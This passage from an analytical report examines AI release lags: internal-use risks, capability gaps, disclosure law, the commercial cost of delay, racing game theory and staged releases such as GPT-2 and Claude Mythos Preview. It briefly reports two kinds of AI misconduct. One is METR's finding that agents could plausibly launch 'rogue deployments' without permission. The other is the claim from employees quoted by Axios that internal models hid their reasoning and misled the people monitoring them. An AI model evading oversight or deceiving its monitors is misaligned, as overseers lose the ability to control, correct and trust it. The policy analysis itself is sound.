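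Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) adds that many of these risks depend as much on the company as on the model. For example, they depend on whether monitoring covers everywhere the model runs and how staff respond when it detects something worrying. A tester who receives the final checkpoint a week before launch can't examine either.

The best outside evidence on internal use comes from a pilot exercise in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR their most capable internal models, along with private information about how they used and monitored them. The exercise ran from 16 February to 16 March 2026, which included the first three weeks of Mythos Preview's wide internal use. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) concludes that the companies' AI agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity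 to start small "rogue deployments", in which agents run without human knowledge or permission, but could not have made these deployments very hard to shut down. METR expected that limit on the agents' abilities to change considerably within months.

Still, some harms depend on public access, above all deliberate misuse. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) argues, like Hobbhahn, that an unreleased model isn't automatically safe, but accepts that testing before release can prevent many harms by outsiders, such as cybercrime or the mass spread of knowledge about weapons.

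The risk of misuse depends heavily on how many people can use the model. If, hypothetically, one person in a million would use a model for a serious attack, a service with 100 million users would have about 100 such people, while a company with 5,000 staff would have a 0.5% chance of employing even one. Employers also monitor their staff, who can't simply open a new account after getting caught. Accidents increase with use too. A reckless act that occurs once in a million sessions may never happen inside the company but could happen every day once the public has the model.

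Hobbhahn's claim therefore holds for harm that a model starts itself, but not for harm that people start with its help. Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview mainly to prevent the second kind, because attackers would have wanted its hacking ability as much as defenders did. Keeping the model from the public was effective against this danger as long as nobody stole the weights.

Patel (2026), a podcast host, argues in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models* that a model too dangerous for the public is also too dangerous to help build its successor. He thinks using the model for that research requires solving every problem that public release does, and more. If a company's monitors can't catch the model helping someone make a bioweapon, he argues, they can't be trusted to catch a group of agents sabotaging the next model.

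The strength of Patel's argument depends on why the model is unfit for release. If determined outsiders can persuade the model to answer requests it should refuse, a company may reasonably let vetted staff use it, because they have little reason to try. If the model deceives people or ignores its limits, the argument is very strong, because staff would be giving highly sensitive work to a model they can't trust.

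*Beware delaying public deployment*, a 2026 note from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, tentatively advises against delaying public release unless the developer also slows development and internal use. It argues that Anthropic should have released Mythos Preview soon after training because that model did not pose a significant risk of global catastrophe. The note says delay probably helps against misuse in the near term, but that the effect is unclear over one to five years and probably harmful after that, partly because defenders and the wider public get less practice with each new level of ability. The near-term benefit deserves more weight than the note gives it, because a release lag lasts only weeks or months, when the note says delay probably helps.

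### How the gap can widen when the lag stays the same

The gap between private and public capability is the difference between the best model a company uses itself and the best one that outsiders can use. A constant release lag doesn't keep this gap constant. On the day of a release, the gap follows the same arithmetic as the ground that a waiting model loses. With growth of g points a year on Epoch's index and L weeks between first internal use and release, it is about

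gap = g × L / 52

The table compares the recent growth rate of about 15 points a year with a rate twice as high. The figures in brackets show how many times longer the private model's tasks could be, based on the rough rule that each 5-point gain doubles a model's time horizon.

| Release lag | Gap at 15 points a year | Gap at 30 points a year |
|---|---|---|
| 6 weeks | 1.7 points (1.3 times) | 3.5 points (1.6 times) |
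| 17 weeks | 4.9 points (2.0 times) | 9.8 points (3.9 times) |
| 26 weeks | 7.5 points (2.8 times) | 15 points (8 times) |

If the rate of progress doubles, a lag of 17 weeks gives staff a model that can handle tasks nearly four times as long as the public's model can, instead of twice as long. The rule for task length dates from 2025 and may not hold for newer models, but the gap in points doubles either way. To keep the gap from growing, the company would have to halve its lag, which would leave less time for thorough testing. A six-week lag, for example, would shrink to three weeks, less than the four weeks of testing that the EU's code of practice considers appropriate.

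The gap between the company's internal model and the public one also grows between launches. If a company releases each model six weeks after finishing it, and releases are seven weeks apart, the public's model is 13 weeks behind just before the next one arrives, or nearly 4 points at the recent rate of improvement.

Patel also expects the lag itself to get longer. Public release requires filters, secure arrangements with cloud companies, legal work and extra training in tasks like making slides, none of which helps a company automate its research. If automated research becomes valuable enough, the leading company may decide that selling its best model isn't worth the distraction. Release lags had not clearly grown by the autumn of 2026, and competition for customers still rewards an early launch. Patel's prediction depends on that reward shrinking, which may happen first at a company with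 a large lead.

A wide gap between the internal and public models leaves governments, safety researchers and the public preparing for a weaker model than the one that already exists. It also concentrates power in the few people who can use the stronger one. But it gives the developer time to warn others and repair vulnerable software before attackers get the same ability, if the developer chooses to use the time that way.

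### What employees told Axios

By November 2026, some employees thought the gap might become permanent. Mills's sources said that Anthropic and OpenAI had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. An Anthropic mathematician had used one, a research version of Claude, to prove the Riemann hypothesis. The sources also said that such models had become difficult or even impossible to control in internal tests, and that the most advanced ones sometimes hid their reasoning or gave the people monitoring them a false account of it.

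Employees disagreed about what to do with models that many of them thought too unsafe to release. Some believed the problem could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. They also debated whether to keep future frontier models internal, perhaps giving outsiders access only through finished products for business or science. Several worried that executives would put profit ahead of safety.

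OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company's responsibility began in training. The spokesperson added that Anthropic might slow down or hold back even at a cost, and that it had already delayed pre-training one recent model to improve security.

The sources are anonymous, and people who are alarmed may be more willing to talk to a reporter. But there are many of them, and neither company's reported reply disputes that the stronger models exist. Anthropic's reply largely accepts Hobbhahn's point. OpenAI's reply, as Mills reports it, is about releases, which leaves open what the company would do about a model it never intends to release. If the sources are right that the models resist control, using them only internally would protect the public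 from misuse but leave the most serious danger inside the company.

### What developers have to disclose

The main American law on this subject is California's SB 53, from September 2025. Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53* (2025) explains that a developer must publish a report on a new frontier model before making it available to third parties. The law does not require this report for internal use alone, so a company can use a model for months without telling the public that it exists.

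The law does cover internal use in other ways. Large developers must publish a general safety framework that addresses catastrophic risk from internal use, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of their assessments of this risk every three months, or on another reasonable schedule. An earlier draft would have made such assessments public, but lawmakers removed that requirement, according to an analysis for the California Assembly. The summaries are now confidential.

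Developers must report critical safety incidents to the same office within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. According to PolicyRisk, a site that tracks legislation, the report must state whether the incident involved internal use, and the public cannot obtain the report through a records request. The law's definition of catastrophic risk starts at events such as death or serious injury to more than 50 people, so an agent that deletes a colleague's experiments is unlikely to count.

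SB 53 also covers only models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and according to Kaplan, most of Anthropic's 2026 models used fewer. If California counts operations the same way, some of the world's strongest models may fall outside the law's definition of a frontier model.

New York and Illinois have also passed laws on frontier AI, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), and New York's takes effect at the start of 2027. Europe's code of practice calls for developers to describe how they have used and expect to use a model, including to develop and test other models. But *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* points out that neither the code nor SB 53 specifies which details developers should give or make public.

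*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) traces gaps in the regulation of internal use to rules designed for products, on the assumption that development ends before use begins and that danger starts when a product reaches the market. Regulators depend almost entirely on company reports for information about an internal model, because they can't buy access to it or read users' complaints as they can with a public model.

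*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* proposes that developers report how their internal models differ from public ones, who may use them, how long they run without human direction, and what share of changes to the training software a human expert reviews. Developers would also publish test scores after each major internal update or every 90 days, whichever came first. Rivals could learn something from these reports, so companies could publish summaries and give sensitive details only to regulators or trusted auditors. That seems a reasonable compromise. But a 90-day limit would have been too slow for Mythos Preview, so the duty to report after major updates would have mattered more in that case.

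Companies' own policies can go further than the law. Under its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promises regular risk reports on all its public models, and on internal models when it determines they could pose significant risks beyond those of the public ones. Anthropic issued a new version of the policy on 24 February 2026, the same day its staff got Mythos Preview, and apparently published a risk report with the new policy. The most capable model in that report was Claude Opus 4.6. After the system card came out, readers asked whether the report should have covered Mythos Preview too.

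There is a good case that Anthropic should have reported the model while it was still in internal use. The company had already seen a large enough leap in ability to introduce a special review, and it later judged the model riskier than its predecessors. In Anthropic's defence, the review had just cleared the model for internal use, and the worst incidents had not yet happened. The matching dates don't prove that Anthropic timed things to avoid disclosure, since it could have avoided the question more easily by giving staff the model a day later. The larger problem is that the policy's wording lets Anthropic decide when an internal model is risky enough to report. Anthropic may well have followed its policy even though the public was unaware of its most capable model for six weeks.

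METR's pilot exercise shows that outsiders can examine internal models without waiting for a release, but participation was voluntary. Companies could redact private information, and any of them could have withdrawn without METR telling the public. METR also left out some unflattering claims that it thought were neither well supported nor central to its findings. It acknowledges that its need for good relations with the companies affected its judgement.

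## What a delay costs when rivals do not wait

A developer that keeps a finished model in-house can use it for research, but it earns no money from the model and learns nothing from public use. Some customers may sign up with a rival, and the developer may lose influence over the rest of the industry. Users go without anything the new model could do that existing models can't.

Once the model launches, the developer mostly stops missing out on income, and users mostly stop missing out on the model's benefits. Losses of customers and influence could last for years, so they matter more to a company deciding whether to wait. The evidence suggests that a delay of a few weeks seldom does lasting damage, unless the developer misses the moment when a new market forms.

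### Deferred revenue

If a model would raise a company's annual revenue R by a share g, holding it for L weeks defers about

deferred revenue = g × R × L / 52

If a new model adds 10% to annual revenue of $50 billion, it brings in $5 billion a year, so a six-week delay defers about $0.58 billion. Kahn (2026) reported in August that Anthropic was on course for $65 billion in annual revenue, and at that level the same delay would defer $0.75 billion. The 10% is an assumption. If a minor update added 1% to revenue of $50 billion, a six-week delay would defer about $58 million.

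The formula probably overstates the loss a little, because customers take time to adopt a new model. Fradkin (2025) found in *Demand for LLMs* that usage jumps at release and levels off within a few weeks. The company also saves the cost of running the model for customers, so it loses less profit than revenue.

Whether the $0.58 billion is deferred or lost depends on when the next model comes out. If the successor keeps its original date, the delayed model has six fewer weeks on sale, and the company never recovers the money. If the delay pushes the successor back too, the first model gets its full time on sale, but the successor's income starts late.

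The largest developers can afford this. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the company's filing for a stock market listing, that Anthropic had $131 billion on hand. The six weeks in the example would cost less than half a percent of that. But Anthropic had also committed roughly $800 billion to computing power. A company with such commitments needs to grow fast, so repeated long delays would hurt it far more than a single one.

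### How quickly customers switch

Losing a few customers for good can cost more than six weeks without sales. Ramp, which provides corporate cards and tracks what businesses buy with them, estimates in *Anthropic's breakout month* that about 4% of business customers cancel each month at both OpenAI and Anthropic. At that rate, a customer stays for 25 months on average. If a delay sent customers worth 1% of the $50 billion to a rival for that long, the company would lose about $1.04 billion, nearly twice the deferred revenue.

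That estimate is probably too high for most delays, because many businesses buy from several suppliers. According to Ramp's *The AI race has a new frontrunner but no clear winner* (2026), 52% of the businesses that use either OpenAI or Anthropic use both. A business that signs up with a rival during a delay can easily add the delayed model a month later.

Positions can also change quickly. Ramp's *Anthropic beats OpenAI on business adoption* reports that Anthropic quadrupled its share of businesses in a year and passed OpenAI in April 2026, by 34.4% to 32.3%. *OpenAI випереджає Anthropic серед бізнес-користувачів* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian report on Ramp's data, says that Anthropic still led in July but OpenAI was growing faster that quarter. Ramp's economist attributed this growth to OpenAI's new GPT-5.6 Sol, which developers increasingly preferred. Ramp's customers lean towards technology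 firms and include few of the largest companies, so the whole market may move more slowly.

It is less clear how much of this movement is direct switching. Ramp ruled out switching as the cause of Anthropic's earlier growth because OpenAI was not losing customers any faster than Anthropic was. Yet Ramp later reported that 43% of Anthropic's customers had switched from another supplier. Both could be true if businesses usually add a second supplier first and drop the old one much later, or not at all.

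Software developers can switch models most easily on OpenRouter, a marketplace that offers hundreds of models through one interface. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, found that the most-used model there typically stayed on top for only a few months. Anthropic, Google and xAI each had the largest share at some point in 2025. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) found that only 6.9% of experienced users who tried a model, and 4.4% of other users, were still active on it in the twelfth week. Some of those who stopped had presumably moved to a newer version from the same company.

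Other findings suggest that firms are more loyal. Demirer and colleagues also found that more than half of firms used a single model in any given month, and that most firms using several concentrated over 90% of their usage on one. These firms appear to try new models without moving much work to them. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) found older versions still in use alongside newer ones, and suggests that companies keep a version once they have tested it and tuned their prompts to it. Switching takes effort, but a large enough saving can justify it. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) cites the startup Lindy, which reportedly moved all its traffic from Claude to the Chinese model DeepSeek to save several million dollars.

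*State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens of OpenRouter traffic, provides the strongest evidence that being late can do lasting harm. It groups users by the month they first tried a model and tracks how many return. Most groups shrink quickly, but about 40% of those who started with Claude 4 Sonnet in May 2025 or Gemini 2.5 Pro in June 2025 were still using it in the fifth month. According to the study, each model was the first to handle some valuable task, so users built their systems around it and had little reason to switch later. GPT-4o mini kept many of its launch users but few who arrived afterwards. Gemini 2.0 Flash never gained a loyal group of users, even though Fradkin found that developers adopted it very quickly.

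The explanation is plausible, but people who try a model in its first month may just be more enthusiastic than those who come later. If the explanation is right, how much a delay hurts a developer depends on what rivals release in the meantime. If its model is still the first to do a valuable job at launch, the developer will lose time but few customers. If a rival's model does the job first, the developer may lose its most loyal customers for as long as they keep those systems.

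### The first Claude

In the summer of 2022, Anthropic finished training a chatbot called Claude. According to Perrigo's TIME profile, *Inside Anthropic*, Amodei decided not to release it and continued safety tests inside the company. OpenAI launched ChatGPT about three months later, and Anthropic released Claude in March 2023.

Amodei has described the delay as roughly six months. In CFR's *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, he said Anthropic waited because it was unsure how safe the new technology was and didn't want to start a race. He said the delay had "real commercial consequences" but set the company's culture. In February 2026, on a podcast that NDTV summarised, he called the delay "very commercially expensive". He said Anthropic had "probably ceded the lead on consumer AI" and the world had probably gained a few months.

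About half of the delay came after ChatGPT's launch, when Anthropic could no longer prevent a race by waiting. Amodei recalled deciding then that Anthropic could release its model, but the release took another three and a half months. Anthropic probably still had testing and product work to do, so it seems unlikely that it could have sold a finished Claude in August 2022. It may have delayed the release by closer to three months than six in order to avoid a race.

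Perrigo estimates that the decision probably cost Anthropic billions of dollars. That is plausible, but it assumes Claude would have been about as successful as ChatGPT. For that, Anthropic would have needed enough computing power to serve millions of people, and its very small staff would have had to turn a research project into a popular product.

Anthropic's late start seems to have done lasting harm among consumers but not among businesses. In *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), a survey of a fairly tech-savvy group, only 8.6% of ChatGPT users had switched to it from another service, compared with 31.1% of Claude users. Most people still started with ChatGPT more than three years after its launch. Even so, the active users in the survey used 2.83 services on average, and only 17.6% used just one. Among businesses, Anthropic had overtaken OpenAI on Ramp's measure by April 2026. Starting late therefore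 hurt when the product was new and its name could come to stand for the whole category, but it didn't prevent Anthropic from winning customers who compared models on their own work.

The case for the delay is also uncertain. The delay may have postponed the race by a few months, but it didn't prevent one, and nobody knows how much it improved safety. Amodei told Perrigo that he suspected it was the right decision, but that "it's not totally clear-cut".

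A later delay set Anthropic back far less. In February 2025, days before the planned launch of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic's safety staff worried that the model could help someone make a bioweapon. According to Bloomberg Businessweek, staff offered to finish the tests in 72 hours without sleep. Amodei told them they would do a bad job that way and should take longer. After almost a week, the staff concluded that the model was less dangerous than they had feared, and Anthropic released it slightly late.

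The delay's direct cost to Anthropic was probably small, though Amodei called the delay "painful" and the company was closing a large investment round at the time. Anthropic's annual revenue was then between $1 billion and $2 billion, so if the new model had added 10% to that, a week's delay would have deferred at most $4 million. Fradkin's data suggest that the delay also put few customers at risk. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out, it mostly replaced Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and usage of the competing models he tracked did not obviously change.

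### Influence on the industry and benefits to users

Some developers argue that they must stay near the front to make the industry safer. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, gives hiring as an example. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a particular safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, which then become more interested in the practice. Amodei thinks this works best for the leading company, but he accepts that being ahead also speeds up the whole field.

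A delay of weeks probably does little to reduce this kind of influence. Anthropic's models were well behind GPT-4 when it published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in 2023, yet OpenAI and Google DeepMind later published similar policies. Delay can even increase a company's influence. Perrigo reports that many people in AI safety saw Anthropic's decision to withhold Claude as a sign that it would put safety ahead of money. A company that fell a year behind would be worse off, since it might lose the staff and revenue it needs to do the research that others copy.

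During a delay, users miss out on the new model's improvement over the best one they can already use. Many would hardly notice. Demirer and colleagues ranked usage by the intelligence of the model and found that even at the 90th percentile, customers were using models well below the best available. Programmers used models close to the best, while people doing translation or role-play were content with much weaker ones. A delay therefore mainly harms users with the hardest problems, some of whom, such as medical researchers, may be doing work of great value to other people.

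### Two companies deciding whether to test

A company may think testing is worthwhile and still skip it because a rival might not wait. Suppose companies A and B each have a finished model and can either test it thoroughly or rush it out. The invented numbers below show how good each outcome is for each company, counting both profit and the company's own interest in avoiding an accident.

| | B tests | B rushes |
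|---|---|---|
| A tests | A gets 5, B gets 5 | A gets 1, B gets 6 |
| A rushes | A gets 6, B gets 1 | A gets 3, B gets 3 |

If B tests, A gets 5 by testing and 6 by rushing. If B rushes, A gets 1 by testing and 3 by rushing. A therefore does better by rushing whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both rush and get 3 each, although they would have got 5 each if both had tested. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and Amodei made the same comparison when he explained to Perrigo why the first Claude was delayed.

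If both companies delay equally, neither can rush alone. The remaining choice is between 5 points each and 3 points each, so both prefer the delay. But an agreement to delay needs some enforcement, because either company can still gain 1 point by secretly breaking it. A penalty of more than 1 point for rushing makes testing the better choice for a company that expects the other to test. If it expects the other to rush, the penalty has to exceed 2 points. With a penalty between 1 and 2 points, both companies will test if they trust each other and rush if they don't.

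Even without a fine, a company that expects an accident to bring lawsuits or new regulation has a private reason to test, beyond what the table includes. This may help explain why OpenAI delayed GPT-6 Astra despite strong competition.

Companies also face the same decision with every new model, which gives them a reason to keep their word. Suppose that each company tests until the other rushes, and then rushes forever. Cheating gains 1 point now but costs 2 points in every later round. If δ is the chance that another round follows, honesty pays when

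5 / (1 − δ) ≥ 6 + 3δ / (1 − δ)

which simplifies to δ ≥ 1/3. That is an easy condition for companies that release models every few weeks. It becomes much harder to meet if a company believes that its next model will decide the race, because later rounds then hardly matter. Each company also has to be able to tell whether the other really tested, and outsiders often can't.

A third company outside the agreement weakens it. Suppose this company launches while A and B are testing, and each of them loses x points as a result. Testing together now gives them 5 − x each, so the gain from cheating rises from 1 to 1 + x, and the chance of another round has to be at least (1 + x)/3 for the agreement to hold. If x is 1, the agreement still gives 4 points each, which is better than 3, but the required chance doubles to two-thirds. If x is more than 2, both companies would rather race than wait.

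The size of x depends mostly on how long the delay lasts and how far behind the outsider is. Open-weight developers trail the frontier by roughly six to nine months, so they would gain little from a shared four-week delay but a great deal from a six-month one. An outsider that is almost level with A and B could take customers within days. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's filing as showing that the company will not slow frontier development alone and wants any slowdown to cover the whole industry, a position the table would predict.

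The table covers only the companies. If both rush and cause a serious accident, the public may lose far more than the few points A and B lose. An agreement can therefore be well worthwhile for society even when x is large enough to make it a bad deal for the companies.

### "Racing to the Precipice"

The best-known formal model of such a race predates all of these products. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability c between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is c − s, so precautions slow it down. The team with the highest score wins, and its AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

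A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the "enmity" between the teams. If e is 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, in which no team can do better by changing its own safety level while the others keep theirs.

They compare three cases. In the first, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. All teams then choose the same safety level, μ/(en), or complete safety if that comes to more than 1. In the second case, each team knows only its own capability x and chooses x/(en − e + 1), with the same upper limit, so weaker teams take more risk. In the third, every team knows every capability. The strongest team always wins, and its safety level depends on its lead Δ over the second-strongest:

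s = Δ / e

This is also at most 1. The leader can be that safe because the second team would have to take so much risk to overtake it that winning wouldn't be worth it.

The table shows the chance of disaster from the paper's formulas when μ is 1. At that value, the largest possible difference in capability matters as much as dropping every precaution.

| What teams know | 2 teams, enmity 1 | 5 teams, enmity 1 | 2 teams, enmity 0.5 | 5 teams, enmity 0.5 |
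|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 80% | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own | 67% | 83% | 56% | 72% |
| Everyone's | 67% | 83% | 42% | 67% |

More teams make the race more dangerous in every row here, mainly because the leader is likely to have a closer rival. The one exception elsewhere in the model is when capability matters much more than risk-taking and teams know only their own strength. Extra teams can then reduce the danger, because only weak teams cut corners and a weak team is less likely to win against many others.

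The teams are safest when they know nothing about their own or each other's capability, because a team that learns it is weak, or that a rival is close, has a reason to drop precautions. But with an enmity of 0.5, the race is safer when teams know everyone's capability than when they know only their own, since a team that can see it is well ahead doesn't need to take risks.

The model leaves out regulators, customers and outside testers, who could use test results to make a developer safer, so it is not a reason for AI companies to keep those results secret. Armstrong and colleagues also note that secrecy can make it harder for companies to build the trust they need to agree on a slower pace.

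The model also differs from a real release race. It has a single winner, while several AI companies have lost first place repeatedly and kept growing. Each team chooses its safety level once and never learns from an accident or a near miss. Precautions only slow a team down, although in practice some training makes an AI model both safer and more useful. All teams suffer equally from a disaster, which leaves out the case of a company that profits from a risk borne mostly by other people. The model's percentages are not forecasts, but its main results on enmity and close rivals fit the two-company game well.

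### A lead as time for testing

Under the formula s = Δ/e, a developer can trade some of its lead for safety. In a release race, the lead is measured in time. A developer that has just finished a model will launch first if its release lag is shorter than *a* + *b* weeks, where *a* is how long a rival will take to finish an equally good model and *b* is how long the rival will then hold it. If the rival needs eight weeks to catch up and four to release, the developer has almost twelve weeks for testing.

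In practice the developer has to guess when its rival will launch. Suppose it thinks weeks 8, 12 and 16 are equally likely. It can test for seven weeks without risking first place, but testing for ten gives it a one-in-three chance of coming second. Since coming second often loses a developer few lasting customers, ten weeks may still be the better choice if the tests are important.

Delaying the release of a finished model erodes the developer's lead in the market, but not necessarily its lead in research, since its staff can keep using the model. Pausing training or internal use does erode the research lead. A developer that fears misuse by the public can therefore gain time while giving up fairly little, but one that fears the model itself has to give up some of its research lead, which is more valuable.

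A close race limits how much time each company can spend on safety work without losing its lead. A developer with a four-month lead can spend three months on new tests and safeguards and still release first, but one with a two-week lead would have to accept second place or persuade its rival to wait too, however much it cares about safety.

### The case for releasing early

The strongest reason to release early is that developers learn things from public use that they can't learn in the laboratory. At the CFR event, Amodei said a company doesn't truly know what its models can do "until they're deployed to a million people". Users find good and bad applications that the developer never expected. Anthropic monitors for the bad ones partly because early signs of a danger in one model can help it prepare for the next, more capable one.

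A release lag postpones this learning, and the effect depends on how often new models arrive. Suppose a company finishes a model every seven weeks and holds each for six. When it finishes a new model, the public has had the previous one for only a week. The company can use what it learns over the next six weeks to improve the new model's safeguards, but it is too late to use it in most of the training. With a lag of fourteen weeks, the previous model would still be unreleased when the new model's training ended.

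Early release also lets the public adjust gradually. Perrigo credits ChatGPT with alerting regulators to risks that Amodei had worried about for years, and Amodei testified to the US Senate in July 2023, eight months after ChatGPT's launch. If OpenAI had kept ChatGPT internal, governments would probably have responded later, and to a more capable first model.

This argument applies more to irregular releases than to delay itself. At 15 index points a year, a release every seven weeks raises the best public score by about 2 points. If every model waits an extra six weeks, the gains arrive later but stay the same size. They grow only if a company skips models or saves up its progress for one large launch. A year between releases would then produce a jump of 15 points. Even a constant delay keeps some progress hidden inside companies, which is a separate reason to release sooner.

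Releasing a model and learning from its use is a bad way to discover harms that can't be undone. If people make a hosted model insulting or inaccurate, the developer can change a filter or withdraw the model, but it can't reverse a biological attack or recall an open model's weights once people have downloaded them. Amodei told the CFR audience that a model able to guide an unskilled person could raise the number of people capable of highly destructive acts from tens of thousands to tens of millions. He had applied the same distinction to Claude 3.7 Sonnet a month earlier. He believed that testing could never fully reveal what a model can do, but he still wanted a proper test for bioweapons before the public had it.

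A release can also push rivals to move faster. ChatGPT set off a rush of investment that reshaped the technology industry, according to Perrigo. The launch alerted regulators, but the rush that followed gave them less time to act. The effect on rivals is probably much smaller for a routine update in 2026, when every large developer is already investing heavily and rivals often learn about a model from leaks before its launch. It could be large again if a company released the first model with a valuable ability that its rivals had thought was years away.

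## Staged release: giving some users the model first

In a staged release, a developer gives successive groups of users access to a model, or publishes successively stronger versions, and decides at each step whether to continue. The release lag therefore differs from user to user. For example, selected organisations got Claude Mythos Preview about nine weeks before the public could use a comparable model.

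A staged release eases the conflict between learning from real use and preventing misuse, because the developer can watch some people use the model before millions have it. How much the developer learns depends on how it designs the stages.

### The choices in a staged release

The developer has to decide who gets the model first. A random sample of ordinary users is the best guide to how the public will behave. Vetted professionals are less likely to misuse the model, but that also means the developer learns little about misuse from them. If the model finds security flaws, the makers of widely used software may benefit most from early access, though they don't represent the public either.

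The early users may get the full model, a smaller one, or the full model with some functions blocked. While they use it, the developer can look for attempted misuse, accidents, and harmless requests that its filters reject. It also needs to decide in advance which results would lead it to expand access and which would lead it to withdraw access. Otherwise, it could release the model on the planned date regardless of what it finds.

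The size of the first group involves a trade-off. Suppose the early users resemble the public, and the model has a hidden fault that causes one serious incident a week for every 10 million users. The developer notices the pattern after three incidents and needs another two weeks to fix it. These numbers are invented.

| Users in the first stage | Incidents per week | Average time until the third incident | Average total before the fix |
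|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 0.1 | 30 weeks | 3.2 |
| 10 million | 1 | 3 weeks | 5 |
| 100 million | 10 | 2 days | 23 |

The smallest group keeps harm lowest only if the developer waits about 30 weeks. If the stage lasts four weeks, there is a 99% chance that fewer than three incidents will happen and the developer will go on to a full release without noticing the fault. With 10 million users, that chance falls to 24%. A short stage with a small group can therefore find common faults but will usually miss rare ones.

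### GPT-2 in 2019

Staged release of language models began with OpenAI's GPT-2, which could continue a piece of text in fairly convincing prose. In February 2019 OpenAI published only the smallest of four versions, with 124 million parameters. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, OpenAI announced in a May update that it would release the rest in stages. It published a version with 355 million parameters that month, one with 774 million in August, and the full model, with 1.5 billion, in November.

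OpenAI feared that people would use the larger versions to produce disinformation and spam. Its report, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), explains that staging leaves time between releases to analyse risks and benefits. VentureBeat quotes OpenAI as adding that findings from the smaller models would inform what it did with the larger ones.

Four research institutions also studied the full model before its release. Cornell University tested how readily people believed its text, and the Middlebury Institute examined how terrorists and extremists could use it. The University of Oregon looked for biases, and the University of Texas at Austin studied whether software could detect the text after someone had trained the model further. In August, OpenAI said it expected to release the full model within a few months, but that findings from these partners or malicious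 use of the 774-million-parameter version could change the plan.

In the Cornell study, people rated the credibility of the model's text at 6.07 out of 10 for the 355-million-parameter version, 6.72 for the 774-million version and 6.91 for the full model. OpenAI wrote that the small increase between the last two made it more inclined to release the full model. The Middlebury researchers, however, showed that extremists could fine-tune GPT-2 to write propaganda for four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadist Islamism.

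Detection wasn't good enough either. OpenAI's own detector caught about 95% of the full model's text, but in August the company had estimated that a useful system would probably need to be 99.9% to 99.99% accurate. If 1% of a million articles were synthetic, a detector that was 95% accurate on both synthetic and human text would flag 9,500 synthetic articles but also 49,500 human ones. At 99.9% accuracy, it would flag 9,990 synthetic articles and only 990 human ones.

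OpenAI released the full model anyway, along with the detector. It had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far", though it acknowledged that it could not know of every threat. The decision was defensible, but OpenAI had never specified what results would have led it to withhold the model. The most useful evidence came from researchers with private access to the full model, while the evidence from public use of the smaller versions was mostly that no harm had come to light.

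Critics objected that holding the model back was pointless if others could build it. By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and Nvidia had trained a similar model with 8.3 billion parameters. According to CSET, the independent researcher Connor Leahy announced that he had replicated the model and would publish it in defiance of OpenAI. The delay still had some value, because a copy in a laboratory is much less available than a free download. In late August, OpenAI knew of no public release of a model as large as the full GPT-2. The developers Hugging Face and the Allen Institute for AI had also held back their larger models.

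By November, though, other organisations had released larger language models. OpenAI kept to its original plan to give the field a "test case of a full staged release process". The last stage therefore served more as a practice run than as protection. Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, defended practice runs to MIT Technology Review, arguing that the field would need historical examples of how to handle high-stakes research and might have to create them itself. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute, praised the gradual process but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted".

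### Levels of access

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) sorts releases into six levels: fully closed, staged, hosted by the developer, available to other software through an API, downloadable, and fully open. Greater openness makes it easier for outsiders to study a system but harder for the developer to control how people use it. Closed systems concentrate power in the few companies rich enough to build them.

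Staged release fits a little awkwardly in this list because it involves moving between the other levels. Solaiman notes that GPT-2 started as a staged release and ended up downloadable. OpenAI's image generator DALL·E 2 moved from hosted access to an API after seven months. It is more useful to ask which level a release starts at, which level it will end at, and whether the developer can move it back.

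A developer can usually restrict access again if the model stays on its own servers. *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) argues that developers should let people use a model without giving them the information needed to copy or modify it. "Use controls" determine who may use the model and for what. They can be technical, such as training the model to refuse certain requests, or procedural, such as vetting users. Other controls prevent people from getting around these by altering the model or building their own version. OpenAI's GPT-3 was an early example, since approved users reached it through a website or an API and never had the weights.

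Shevlane also explains why publishing an incomplete model doesn't work well. Microsoft researchers worried that their chatbot DialoGPT would produce offensive text, so they published the model without the code that generated its replies. Users couldn't generate replies without that code, but anyone who found a substitute online could use the model without restriction. A developer that hosts its model as a service can block some uses, allow others, and change these rules later.

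### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

In April 2026, Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview only to organisations that maintain important software, and allowed them to use it only for cybersecurity. It restricted the release because the model could find and exploit unknown flaws, or zero-days, in major operating systems and web browsers. Anthropic notes that its own safety policy didn't require this restriction.

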